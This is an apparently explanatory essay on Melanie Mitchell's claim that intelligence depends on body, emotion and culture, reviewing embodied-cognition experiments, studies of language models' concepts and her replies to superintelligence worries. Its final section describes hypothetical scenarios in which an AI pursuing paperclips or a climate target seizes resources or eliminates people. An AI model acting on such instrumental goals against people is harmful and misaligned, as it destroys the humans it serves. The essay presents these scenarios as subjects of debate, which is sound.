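# "Intelligence is all in the brain": Melanie Mitchell's fourth fallacy about AI

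## What Mitchell says and where the idea comes from

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. In April 2021 she published *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a short paper about why people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keep expecting too much too soon. She argues that they share four mistaken assumptions, which she calls fallacies. The fourth, headed "Intelligence is all in the brain", is the assumption that intelligence can be separated from the body, emotions, culture and surroundings of the creature that has it, so that engineers could build it without the rest.

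Mitchell also uses the fourth fallacy to cast doubt on a scenario that worries many writers on AI risk, in which a superintelligence pursues a goal such as making paperclips and uses up the Earth in doing so. "Superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field.

Mitchell came to AI through the study of analogy. She was teaching high-school mathematics in New York when she read Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and she persuaded him to give her an internship. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), the two then spent six years on Copycat, a program for puzzles such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what does 'pqrs' change to?" She finished her doctorate in 1990, when AI's reputation was so poor that people advised her to keep "artificial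 intelligence" out of her job applications.

Mitchell's paper sets out to explain AI winters, the periods when optimism about AI gives way to disappointment and funding cuts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the mid-1970s two discouraging government reports, one British and one American, had led to sharp cuts in funding. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists wrote down. These failed too, because the specialists relied on a great deal of everyday knowledge that they never thought to include. Mitchell's most recent example is the self-driving car, which several companies had promised for 2020. She thinks the cycle repeats because nobody understands intelligence well enough to judge how much of it remains to be built.

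The first fallacy Mitchell describes is treating success at a narrow task, such as chess, as a step along a continuum to general intelligence. The second is assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. The third is describing programs with words like "read", "learn" and "goal" and then taking those words literally.

### From the computer model of mind to the brain in a vat

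Mitchell begins her account of the fourth fallacy with the information-processing model of mind from mid-twentieth-century psychology. In this model, the mind is a kind of computer that takes in, stores, processes and outputs information. The body handles perception at the input and behaviour at the output, and all thinking happens in between, in the brain. If so, thinking could in theory be separated from the body. Mitchell mentions the extreme corollary that people will one day upload their minds to computers.

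Simon and his colleague Allen Newell set out the version that shaped AI in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns called symbols, joins them into structures called expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Any general-purpose computer closely resembles such a system. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough system of this type could show general intelligence if it were organised the right way. They took human intelligence as the standard, so the system's behaviour had to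 suit its ends and adapt to its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

Mitchell takes the hypothesis to mean that a digital computer could reach general intelligence without any of the non-symbolic processes of brain or body. That seems to be the right reading of the word "sufficient", but Newell and Simon also place their system in a wider world of objects. One of its expressions stands for an object only if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on it. They left open whether the system gets that connection through years of handling things or because an engineer wired it in. They also called the hypothesis empirical and wrote that it "could indeed be false". So Mitchell's complaint about an unexamined assumption fits the field that developed afterwards better than it fits the lecture.

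In the 1990s and 2000s, machine learning, in which programs build predictive models from data, displaced the symbolic approach. Its methods came mostly from statistics at first, and deep neural networks, whose layered design is loosely inspired by the brain, became prominent only around 2010. In Mitchell's view, the newer methods gave the body no larger role than the old ones had, and people who work on neural networks still generally assume that what happens inside the head is enough for intelligence. She compares today's networks to the brain in a vat, a philosophical thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it signals. A network passively takes in data and puts out instructions, without a body to interact with the world. She grants that robots and self-driving cars are physically present in the world, but considers their interactions with it, and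 the feedback they get, quite limited. The comparison is a little loose, since in the usual telling the brain in the vat does get feedback from the scientist's computer, which responds to whatever the brain tries to do. A network that learns from a fixed set of text gets no such feedback while it learns, and this matters much more to her argument than the lack of a physical body.

Mitchell says the same assumption leads to the belief that human-level AI is mostly a matter of matching the brain's computing capacity and then finding suitable software. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated that the largest networks were a few orders of magnitude short of the brain's trillions of connections and trusted "the hardware people" to make up the difference. She also quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would match the brain, and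 adds, "No body needed!" She contrasts both with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that steady improvement in chips let researchers keep believing they were making progress long after they had reached a dead end.

### Two claims under one heading

Mitchell's alternative to the information-processing model is embodied cognition, a research programme in cognitive science based on the idea that thinking depends on the body's systems for perception, action and emotion. She cites findings from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics to support it. From this she infers that general intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world and learns from the results (the "body claim").

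In a paragraph that begins "Related to the theory of embodied cognition", Mitchell changes the subject. She argues that emotions and the "irrational" biases of social life, which people tend to regard as obstacles to clear thinking, are part of what makes intelligence possible. She writes that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system, whose interconnected parts include emotions, desires, a sense of selfhood and autonomy, and a commonsense understanding of the world. The integration claim, then, is that general intelligence cannot be separated from emotions, biases, culture, selfhood and common sense. Mitchell relies almost entirely on this claim when she turns to Bostrom and to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who shares his worry.

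The body claim and the integration claim are easy to confuse because both involve emotion, but either could be true without the other. If a robot had to learn about cups and doors by handling them, and became very capable without ever feeling anything, the body claim would be right and the integration claim wrong. If a program with no body picked up human values, prejudices and common sense from human writing, and could not have become intelligent without them, the integration claim would be right and the body claim wrong.

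A month earlier, Mitchell had treated these as two separate fallacies. In March 2021 she gave a talk with the same title as the paper at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarise the talk as a list of five fallacies. The fourth is that intelligence and learning are best understood as happening only inside the brain. She said it leads people to believe that a program could learn common sense from data, "without substantial interaction with the world". The fifth is that intelligence can be characterised "purely", without reference to the limitations, biases, strategies or goals of any particular kind of agent. Her examples of such features were human curiosity, the way learners follow other people's gaze, and aims such as cooperation and imitation.

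In the talk, Mitchell also made an argument that is not in the paper. All the evidence about integration comes from humans and other animals, so someone could object that evolution happened to build us that way and engineers need not do the same. Mitchell answered that it would be "too hasty" to dismiss these traits as quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. This caution is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that every such system *does* need them, and without one the integration claim remains a claim about people.

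According to the summary of the talk, Mitchell's point was that the brain's workings are hard to understand unless one looks at the brain as part of a body in particular surroundings. She was not proposing that something beyond the brain produces intelligence. The paper's heading invites that misunderstanding, and readers who had only the heading to go on often took her to mean something cruder than she did. She told the podcast host Jim Rutt, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 036* (2021), that most of the hostile mail about the paper concerned this fallacy. Correspondents pointed out that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed, or that a person who loses an arm is still intelligent and a person who loses a head is not. Mitchell thought these arguments specious. They do count against the heading if it is taken literally, but not against her claim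 about the body, which concerns how a mind comes to have its concepts.

At a second Santa Fe workshop, in April 2022, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa properly distinguished the role of bodily movement in the mind's development from its role in thinking at a given moment. Patients under certain drugs keep thinking while completely paralysed, so thinking at a given moment cannot consist in bodily movement. In their report on the workshop, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) start from the observation that every intelligent system, including artificial ones, has a body in some minimal sense. They write that "the deeper question" is whether the body plays a substantive role in the intelligence.

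### How strong a charge "fallacy" is

In logic, a fallacy is an argument whose conclusion does not follow. Mitchell uses the word more loosely, and when Rutt objected that one of her four (the one about misleading words) was not really a fallacy, she agreed that the term might not be right. She accuses other people of relying on something that nobody has shown. Her key sentence about the parts of human intelligence is "It's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated." Just before it, she writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and cultural bias. She is pointing out a lack of support rather than proving that separation is impossible, and at the end of the paper she lists the extent to which the dimensions of human cognition "can be disentangled" among the open questions. In her slides for a January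 2022 lecture on the paper, she rephrases the whole fallacy as a question about how embodied, and how socially and culturally embedded, intelligence needs to be.

Mitchell's own opinion goes further than her argument, and she usually makes the difference clear. In 2021, Quanta Magazine asked her whether a machine needs a body to make analogies as people do. She said that the AI community had no consensus but that her "intuition" was yes, because some visual puzzles require a sense of three-dimensional space that she associates with having moved around in the world. On The Jim Rutt Show, she said that most of the evidence is against intelligence without emotions. Rutt replied that this might be true only of human intelligence, and asked how humanlike an AI has to be. Mitchell answered that machines that work among people, such as self-driving cars, need a deep understanding of human motives,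 and that she did not know whether a machine without anything like emotion could have it. She also said that we do not know enough about intelligence to tell whether a purely rational being like Mr Spock of *Star Trek* is possible. She added that she considers intelligent machines very possible, but hard to build.

Mitchell does not say that science has ruled out superintelligent machines, and it has not. But some of the paper's language is less careful and could easily give readers that impression. She calls the predictions about superintelligence "lurid" and "plagued by flawed intuitions".

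### The claim after ChatGPT

The paper reappeared in 2023 in *Mind Design III*, an MIT Press anthology on the philosophy of AI edited by John Haugeland, Carl Craver and Colin Klein, which also includes Newell and Simon's lecture. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and discussion had turned to large language models, networks that learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. These models are closer than any earlier system to the bodiless, passive learner that Mitchell had described.

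In March 2024 Mitchell applied her argument to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which had become the declared goal of the leading AI companies. The founders of the field wanted machines that could do everything people do, but folding laundry proved much harder to automate than chess, and she noted that proponents of AGI had since narrowed the term to cover only "cognitive" tasks. That definition assumes that cognition can be cleanly separated from the rest of intelligence, which many who study human and animal minds doubt. Mitchell also put more weight than before on society, arguing that people owe much of their intelligence to the culture around them and that their goals develop from innate needs and social life together, rather than being a fixed objective they are given to maximise. At the end she said it was unclear whether a science of AI would resemble the science of human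 intelligence or something more like astrobiology, which has to make predictions about things no one has ever seen. That uncertainty weakens the inference from people to machines.

In an interview in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, 2025), Mitchell called AI "somewhat dualist" from its beginnings, meaning that researchers had always assumed they could separate intelligence from "all that body stuff". She gave the moral example of an instruction to do no harm, which has to allow for vaccinating a child, which hurts but is for the child's own good. She was not sure that a machine could learn such a concept without acting in the world. "It might be possible," she said, "but I don't think we know yet."

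Mitchell took a firmer position in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She sides with the researchers who hold that training on language alone will not produce human intelligence, because human learning is entirely different. People seek information out, intervene in the world and care what happens, while a language model has no body, no conception of itself as a self and no desires of its own. She writes that most of the field considered all this irrelevant, and that the success of the models has encouraged the belief that intelligence exists in a "pristine and rational form" apart from bodies and emotions. She concedes that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. But she takes the models' uneven performance as evidence that something is still missing, and concludes that whatever internal models of the world they have "are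 not like ours". This conclusion is more modest than the claim that intelligence depends on having a body, since a system could understand the world in a very unhuman way and still be generally intelligent, or dangerous.

A few weeks later the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her what had surprised her most in recent years. She replied, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that AI had come so far merely by learning from vast quantities of text and pictures that people had made. "I never would've dreamed it," she added. Strogatz was thinking of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem about distances between points, which an AI system had recently solved by combining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell agreed that this was creative. She also recommended a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that mathematical ideas grow out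 of bodily experience, so she evidently still thinks the body matters. When Strogatz wondered how long human mathematicians would be needed, she returned to the point behind her second fallacy: what is hard for people, such as pure mathematics, tends to be easier for machines.

Her surprise counts against the body claim in particular. At the 2021 workshop, she said the fourth fallacy leads people to believe, mistakenly, that machines could get commonsense understanding from data without much interaction with the world. Five years later, machines had got far more from data than she had thought possible, though she still denies that this amounts to humanlike understanding. Her surprise counts less against the integration claim, because the data were people's writings and pictures, which are full of human culture and bias.

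## Whether intelligence needs a body

Mitchell takes her definition of embodied cognition from the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, who holds that people's knowledge of concepts depends on their bodies. The rival view is that the mind stores concepts in an "amodal" code that keeps no trace of the senses, as a shop's computer might use a number for lemons. On the embodied account, a person's concept of a lemon consists partly of how lemons look, taste and feel in the hand, and thinking about lemons uses the same brain systems as seeing, tasting and holding them. Fincher-Kiefer describes thoughts as "inextricably associated with" perception, action and emotion.

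Evidence for the view that intelligence needs a body comes from several fields. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control the senses and movement, and abstract thought seems to use neural "maps" of the body and its surroundings. Mitchell quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson pointed out that people often talk about abstract things in bodily terms, as when they say that they grasp an idea, that prices climb or that a friend is warm. Lakoff and Johnson think these metaphors show how people reason as well as how they talk. Developmental psychologists add that babies learn about objects by grabbing, banging and dropping them.

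### Experiments that failed a second time

For some years, laboratory experiments seemed to confirm this in detail. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand either towards the body or away from it. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards you. If understanding the sentence involves the motor system, you should answer faster by moving your hand towards yourself than away. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

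In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a later version of the task with 1,278 people in 18 laboratories. They decided in advance to treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible, and none of the laboratories found a reliable effect. The direction described in a sentence made no difference to which movement was easier. When native English speakers heard a sentence about movement towards them, they took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to begin a movement towards the body and 1,929 to begin one away from it. For sentences about movement away, the averages were 1,941 and 1,942.

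Another classic finding was that people who hold a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile, find cartoons funnier. According to *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value* (2026), 17 laboratories with more than 1,800 participants failed to reproduce it. Defenders of the finding blamed the video cameras used in the replication and found the effect again without cameras, but the difference between filmed and unfilmed participants was only marginally significant.

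These failures do not discredit the whole field. Morey and colleagues point out that their result does not affect the evidence from brain imaging. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* (2023), a consensus paper, concludes that language uses some of the same brain resources as perception and movement, at least in some contexts, though the role of this overlap is still unclear. Motor activity when someone hears the word "kick" could be part of understanding the word or a side effect of having understood it.

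Cuccio, Montalti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the embodiment of language*, treat it as settled that language is embodied and say that researchers now ask how, when and to what extent. They introduce a collection of new studies, including one in which English verbs for hand and foot movements engaged the motor systems of Italian speakers with English as a second language. In people, language may well be embodied only to some extent and under some conditions. That supports Mitchell much less than the stronger claim that human thinking always depends on the body, because if people can do some thinking without the motor system, a machine might be able to think without one too.

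The retreat also makes the theory difficult to test. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) criticizes the field for muddled concepts and a lack of attempts at falsification, and notes that researchers have cited the pen-handing effect in support of three different theories. *Minds in movement* (2024) mentions critics who find the core premises of embodied cognition "unacceptably vague" or "nothing new". This vagueness matters for AI. Many current models combine images with text, and programs that learn in games or simulators perceive and act, so on a loose reading of Fincher-Kiefer's definition, these machines already have embodied concepts. Mitchell clearly wants a stricter standard than the definition provides.

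Experiments on infants ought to bear more directly on the body claim, since it is mainly about learning. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) studied 96 three-month-old babies in Sweden, who were too young to reach and grasp properly. A third of them wore Velcro mittens for about ten minutes a day over two weeks, which let them pick up a toy block by swiping at it. Another third watched a parent lift a block and touch it to their hand, and the rest had no training. The mittens gave no advantage. Between the two laboratory visits, the total number of reaches rose from 83 to 124 in the mittens group, from 74 to 114 among the babies who watched, and from 84 to 133 among the untrained babies. Earlier results were mixed. Two studies found immediate gains, and *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants’ Object Exploration* describes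 babies who explored objects more two months after the training ended.

None of this is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a body, because the babies without mittens still had hands and waved them during the two weeks. No one can ethically raise a child without bodily experience, so studies of children cannot show what a mind would be like without it.

### What it might mean to need a body

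The claim that intelligence needs a body could mean only that bodies shape human thought. It could also mean that a mind can acquire concepts only through bodily experience, or that having a body is part of what intelligence is, which would make a bodiless thinker impossible by definition.

Nearly all the experiments are about how bodies shape human thought, and they are fairly good evidence that bodies do shape it. The stronger claim that intelligence needs a body requires bodily experience to be the only way to acquire concepts, or at least the many concepts that general intelligence requires, for machines as well as people. Mitchell does not say that having a body is part of the definition of intelligence, and her argument does not depend on it.

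Some evidence from humans counts against the idea that concepts come only through the relevant experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite studies in which people born with limited vision understood colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people. They must have learned a great deal about colour from conversation. But they also had touch, hearing and a body, so the studies do not test a mind that has only language.

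### Chalmers on thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024), a philosopher at New York University, responds to a popular argument that language models cannot think because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack. "Grounding" here means the connection between a word or concept and the perceptions and actions it concerns. Chalmers considers the more extreme case, asking whether there could be a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. An earlier version of the idea is Avicenna's floating man, from the eleventh century, whom God creates in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and who would still be sure that he exists.

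Chalmers asks the reader to imagine an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, and he holds that what is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason it isn't. He considers two possible reasons, that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience and that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. He finds good evidence that these claims hold for some concepts and some thinking, but poor evidence that they hold for all. The concept "red" plausibly involves vision, but it is much less plausible that "two" does. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the view that human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

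A pure thinker could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "painful" or "loud", and perhaps not "walking" or "dancing" either. It would know the outside world mostly as a structure, much as an equation describes something without showing what it looks like. Being able to read and talk would help a great deal. It could then think about Barack Obama or water, because the words it received would trace back, through other speakers, to the actual man and the actual substance.

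One could object to Chalmers that thinking has a hidden bodily nature, as water has a hidden chemical one, so his arithmetical machine only seems to think. He replies that the machine would still be doing something that is in many ways as good as thinking, which he calls "schminking". For AI risk this reply is surely enough, since a dangerous plan is no safer when a machine reaches it by schminking. But showing that a bodiless thinker is possible does not show that anyone could train one. Chalmers himself considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. His argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that having a body is part of what intelligence is, but Mitchell's claim is about how a mind gets its concepts, and that has to be tested with experiments on machines.

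### What language models get from text

In one of the most direct experiments, Xu and colleagues had four language models rate about 4,400 words that large groups of people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities not directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting, pleasant or easy to picture a word is. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five asked about actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or the torso. For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another.

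| Type of scale | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six of the matches on senses and movement. It had learned from images as well as text, and its improvement over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues conclude that a human-level grasp of concepts seems to require considerable sensory and motor input. Their results support that for concepts *like ours*. But a system that misjudges how much people experience a flower with their torso has failed to imitate a human, which is weak evidence that it lacks intelligence. The four models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) are also old by now.

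Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In their first experiment, they asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. They sorted the answers by type and measured how well the pattern matched people's answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. No model scored above 0.37, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better, and all the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

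The gap nearly closed when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns for their connection with things like touch, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and on this task larger models did do better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that track some of these dimensions, and strengthening those features could make a model list more properties of the matching type. So the models have much of the information that people get from bodily and social life, but without a direct prompt they do not use it as people do. This fits Mitchell's conclusion that the models' picture of the world is "not like ours", but not the idea that a learner without a body cannot get the information at all.

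Text evidently carries more sensory information than one might guess. Chalmers cites work showing that a model trained only on text arranges colours internally in almost the same way as a model trained on pictures. He also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised exams as the version that could process images. People with eyes wrote the text, however, and Chalmers accepts that this is an indirect sort of sensory grounding. If indirect grounding is enough, a machine may not need a body to be intelligent, even if its intelligence depends on the writers having had bodies.

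### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of this because, in the book that Mitchell recommends, Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez trace it to bodily metaphors, in which numbers become points along a path and sets become containers. The Erdős problem that an AI system solved in 2026 concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It is a problem in geometry, the one area of mathematics that Chalmers hesitated about, because it might require spatial thinking.

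Lakoff and Núñez could still be right about where people got their mathematics. The system learned from what human mathematicians had written, and so picked up whatever their bodies had contributed. But it then went beyond them without a body of its own, which we wouldn't expect if intelligence needed one. In his conversation with Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, Strogatz called human embodiment "our only hope" of staying useful in mathematics, especially applied mathematics, which takes much of its inspiration from nature. He then predicted that the machines' lack of bodies would "be solved before long". Mitchell wondered whether success in pure mathematics might be like Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not lead to much in other fields. That is a reasonable doubt about how general the ability is, but it concerns her first fallacy rather than her fourth.

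### What a body might supply

Carlsmith estimated that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, to which Mitchell joked, "No body needed!" In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a reviewer on the online forum LessWrong treated her objection as a question of how much computing power the body adds. The reviewer suggests that people doing geometry may use their eyes, arms and hands so intensely that the body adds to the brain's computing power, but says that even multiplying the total by 2, 10 or 100 makes no difference in the long run.

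Multiplying the requirement by 2, 10 or 100 raises it to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, 10<sup>16</sup> or 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. To make up the difference, computing power has to double once, about 3.3 times or about 6.6 times, respectively. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a given sum will buy doubles every two years. Then the worst case, a factor of 100, delays human-level AI by about 13 years, though a developer willing to spend more could shorten the wait.

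The arithmetic is fine, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection. A commenter on the review pointed out that the body does almost no computing, since the brain drives all but the most primitive reflexes. But the body provides a way to run experiments. A baby can push a block and see what happens, then push it differently or leave it alone. Because only one thing has changed, the comparison shows what caused what more clearly than thousands of hours of video would. A body also gives an animal reasons to learn, since it has to eat. Extra operations per second don't supply experiments or reasons to learn. Both belong to what Carlsmith called "the right software", which he said "may be very hard to create". His estimate is therefore not evidence that a machine can do without a body, though Mitchell's joke doesn't undermine the estimate either.

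The same commenter made a large concession, however. The body need not resemble a human one, and an accurate simulation would do as well.

### Robots and software agents

Robots and driverless cars can provide only limited evidence about whether intelligence needs a body. They have bodies of a kind, so a brilliant robot would be consistent with Mitchell's claim that it does. A clumsy robot would show that physical skill is hard to build, a point she makes in discussing her second fallacy. A robot would count against her claim only if most of its competence had come from somewhere other than its body. There is some evidence of this, since Chalmers reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what a text-only model has learned to controlling physical action, with brief further training.

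Machines without bodies are a better test of whether intelligence needs a body, but people disagree about whether current ones are intelligent. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. They called the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias, because people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group, takes the opposite view. It likens language models to sophisticated "calculators" for words and denies that disembodied language is a sufficient test of intelligence.

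The alien example is weaker than it looks, because we would assume that the alien had grown up somewhere, doing things. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that serious critics do not think bodies are metaphysically special. As he understands them, they argue that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it.

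If that is the point, software agents have a good claim to meet it. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, changes one line and runs it again is doing much what the baby does with the blocks. Developers also train such agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, so the agents learn from the results of their own actions. They are no longer the passive brain in a vat that Mitchell described in 2021. They act only on files and web pages, which won't teach them how a wet cup slips. But Mitchell complained that networks did not interact with the world through "any kind of body", and a computer terminal might count as one kind. If it does, intelligence may need a body without this being an obstacle to AI, because software agents already have one. If Mitchell insists on a physical body, the obstacle remains, but she needs evidence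 that acting on physical things teaches something general intelligence requires, and that neither human writing nor action in software can teach it. The experiments on people were not designed to show that, and the experiments on language models have so far found differences from human concepts rather than a limit on intelligence.

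## The argument against superintelligence and the replies to it

Mitchell's argument against superintelligence depends on the idea that even if a machine can do without a body, it might still need emotions, a social life and common sense to outthink people. She directs the argument at two scenarios, one from Bostrom and one from Russell.

### Paperclips and carbon dioxide

Bostrom's scenario illustrates the orthogonality thesis from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Another of his theses, instrumental convergence, is that an agent with almost any final goal will do better if it survives, improves itself and acquires resources. In the scenario, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make paperclips. It therefore takes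 over the world's resources for its factories, and humanity dies out, although harming people was never the machine's goal.

In Russell's scenario, people tell a superintelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it concludes that the way to do this is to get rid of people. Both stories are about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want.

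Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), traces the orthogonality thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and says most engineers take it for granted. A self-driving car will go to any address you give it, and making it a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Reinforcement learning likewise accepts whatever reward signal the designer supplies.

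### Mitchell's argument step by step

Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a 2019 op-ed for The New York Times, was replying to an op-ed by Russell in the same newspaper. Her 2021 paper repeats the argument in more careful words. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The scenarios need a machine that surpasses people in general ability and keeps a computer's speed, precision and programmability, yet lacks humanlike common sense.
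2. Human intelligence is strongly integrated, with common sense bound up with emotion and selfhood.
3. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that these parts can be separated.
4. So there is no good reason to expect the kind of machine that the scenarios need.

The conclusion follows only if machine intelligence has to be integrated the way human intelligence is. Mitchell thinks it does, mainly because human intelligence evolved largely to help people live in groups. Apparent defects, such as emotions and "irrational" biases, may be what makes us generally intelligent social beings instead of "narrow savants". She adds in a footnote that machines will need the same basic knowledge of the world as people if they are to work with us. That is a good reason to want humanlike machines, but it shows only that a machine without human traits would work poorly with people, not that it would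 be incapable.

The op-ed also makes stronger claims that the paper leaves out. Mitchell writes that a generally intelligent machine's goals will develop along with its other qualities as it becomes part of human society, and that its common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues them. Without these, she says, general intelligence "cannot exist". A few lines later she says she believes that neither people nor machines living among them could be generally intelligent without such apparent defects, but admits "I can't prove it". She ends by saying that speculation about superintelligence cannot serve as a basis for AI policy. But if neither side can prove its view of intelligence, a cautious government would want to prepare for the possibility that she is wrong.

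Mitchell also predicted that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Less than seven years later, some researchers argued in *Nature* that it had already arrived, so her forecast now looks much too confident. Russell would have thought preparation urgent even if she had been right. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. Mitchell replies that we can't define the problem, let alone solve it, until we understand intelligence better.

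### Whether a thinking computer could add fast

Mitchell also doubts that a thinking machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She takes this point from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers, "perhaps not". Your neurons do an enormous amount of computing, but you can't use them to add up your grocery bill directly, because conscious thought happens at a higher level and has no access to them. Hofstadter considers this lucky, because a mind that could reach its own neurons would get "addle-brained". A thinking program would likewise have to struggle through the sum much as we do, even though the chips it ran on could add perfectly.

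Language models have turned out rather like this. OpenAI's GPT-3 ran on chips that do billions of additions a second. Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, a podcast interview with Mitchell, mentions that the model could add some three-digit numbers that did not seem to be in its training data, but failed with longer ones.

But a model that adds badly can call a calculator, or write a line of code and have the computer run it. It then gets the right answer almost at once, even though Hofstadter's barrier remains. So Hofstadter was right about how a thinking program might be built, but this does little to support Mitchell's argument, because a dangerous machine doesn't have to do fast arithmetic itself if it can use a tool that does.

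In her defence, people have calculators too, and a calculator is useful only to someone who knows what to work out, so access to arithmetic won't make a machine superhuman. But other advantages of computers might make it so. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Hub in 2023 that digital machines can pass on what they learn in ways that people can't, and can read the whole internet very quickly.

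### What is possible and what is likely

Mitchell's evidence about what is likely doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. Her paper blurs this difference by quoting the thesis without the words "more or less" and "in principle". She gave the full wording in a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, where she argued that a generally intelligent system's goals would probably have to develop through "its own social and cultural upbringing". That view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but Mitchell told Harris that she did not believe the thesis "at all", which goes well beyond her evidence.

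However, neither the thesis nor Russell's examples establish which combinations of intelligence and goals engineers will actually produce. A car accepts any address because its designers kept the choice of destination separate from the driving, which is easy to do in a narrow system. Reinforcement learning accepts any reward signal, but not every signal will necessarily make a machine intelligent. A machine that learned only from a count of paperclips might get very good at bending wire and learn nothing else.

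If general intelligence comes from training on human writing, the machine will absorb a lot of human culture whether or not its designers want it to. A commenter on *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* suggested that Mitchell should have argued this. The commenter wrote that it would be exceedingly difficult to build an AI that wanted unlimited paperclips and had no other human values, because people produce the training data. This is a good reason to think that the paperclip maker is unlikely, but a weaker reason to think that misalignment is, since a machine could pick up most human values and still rank something else above them.

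### Knowing what people want and caring about it

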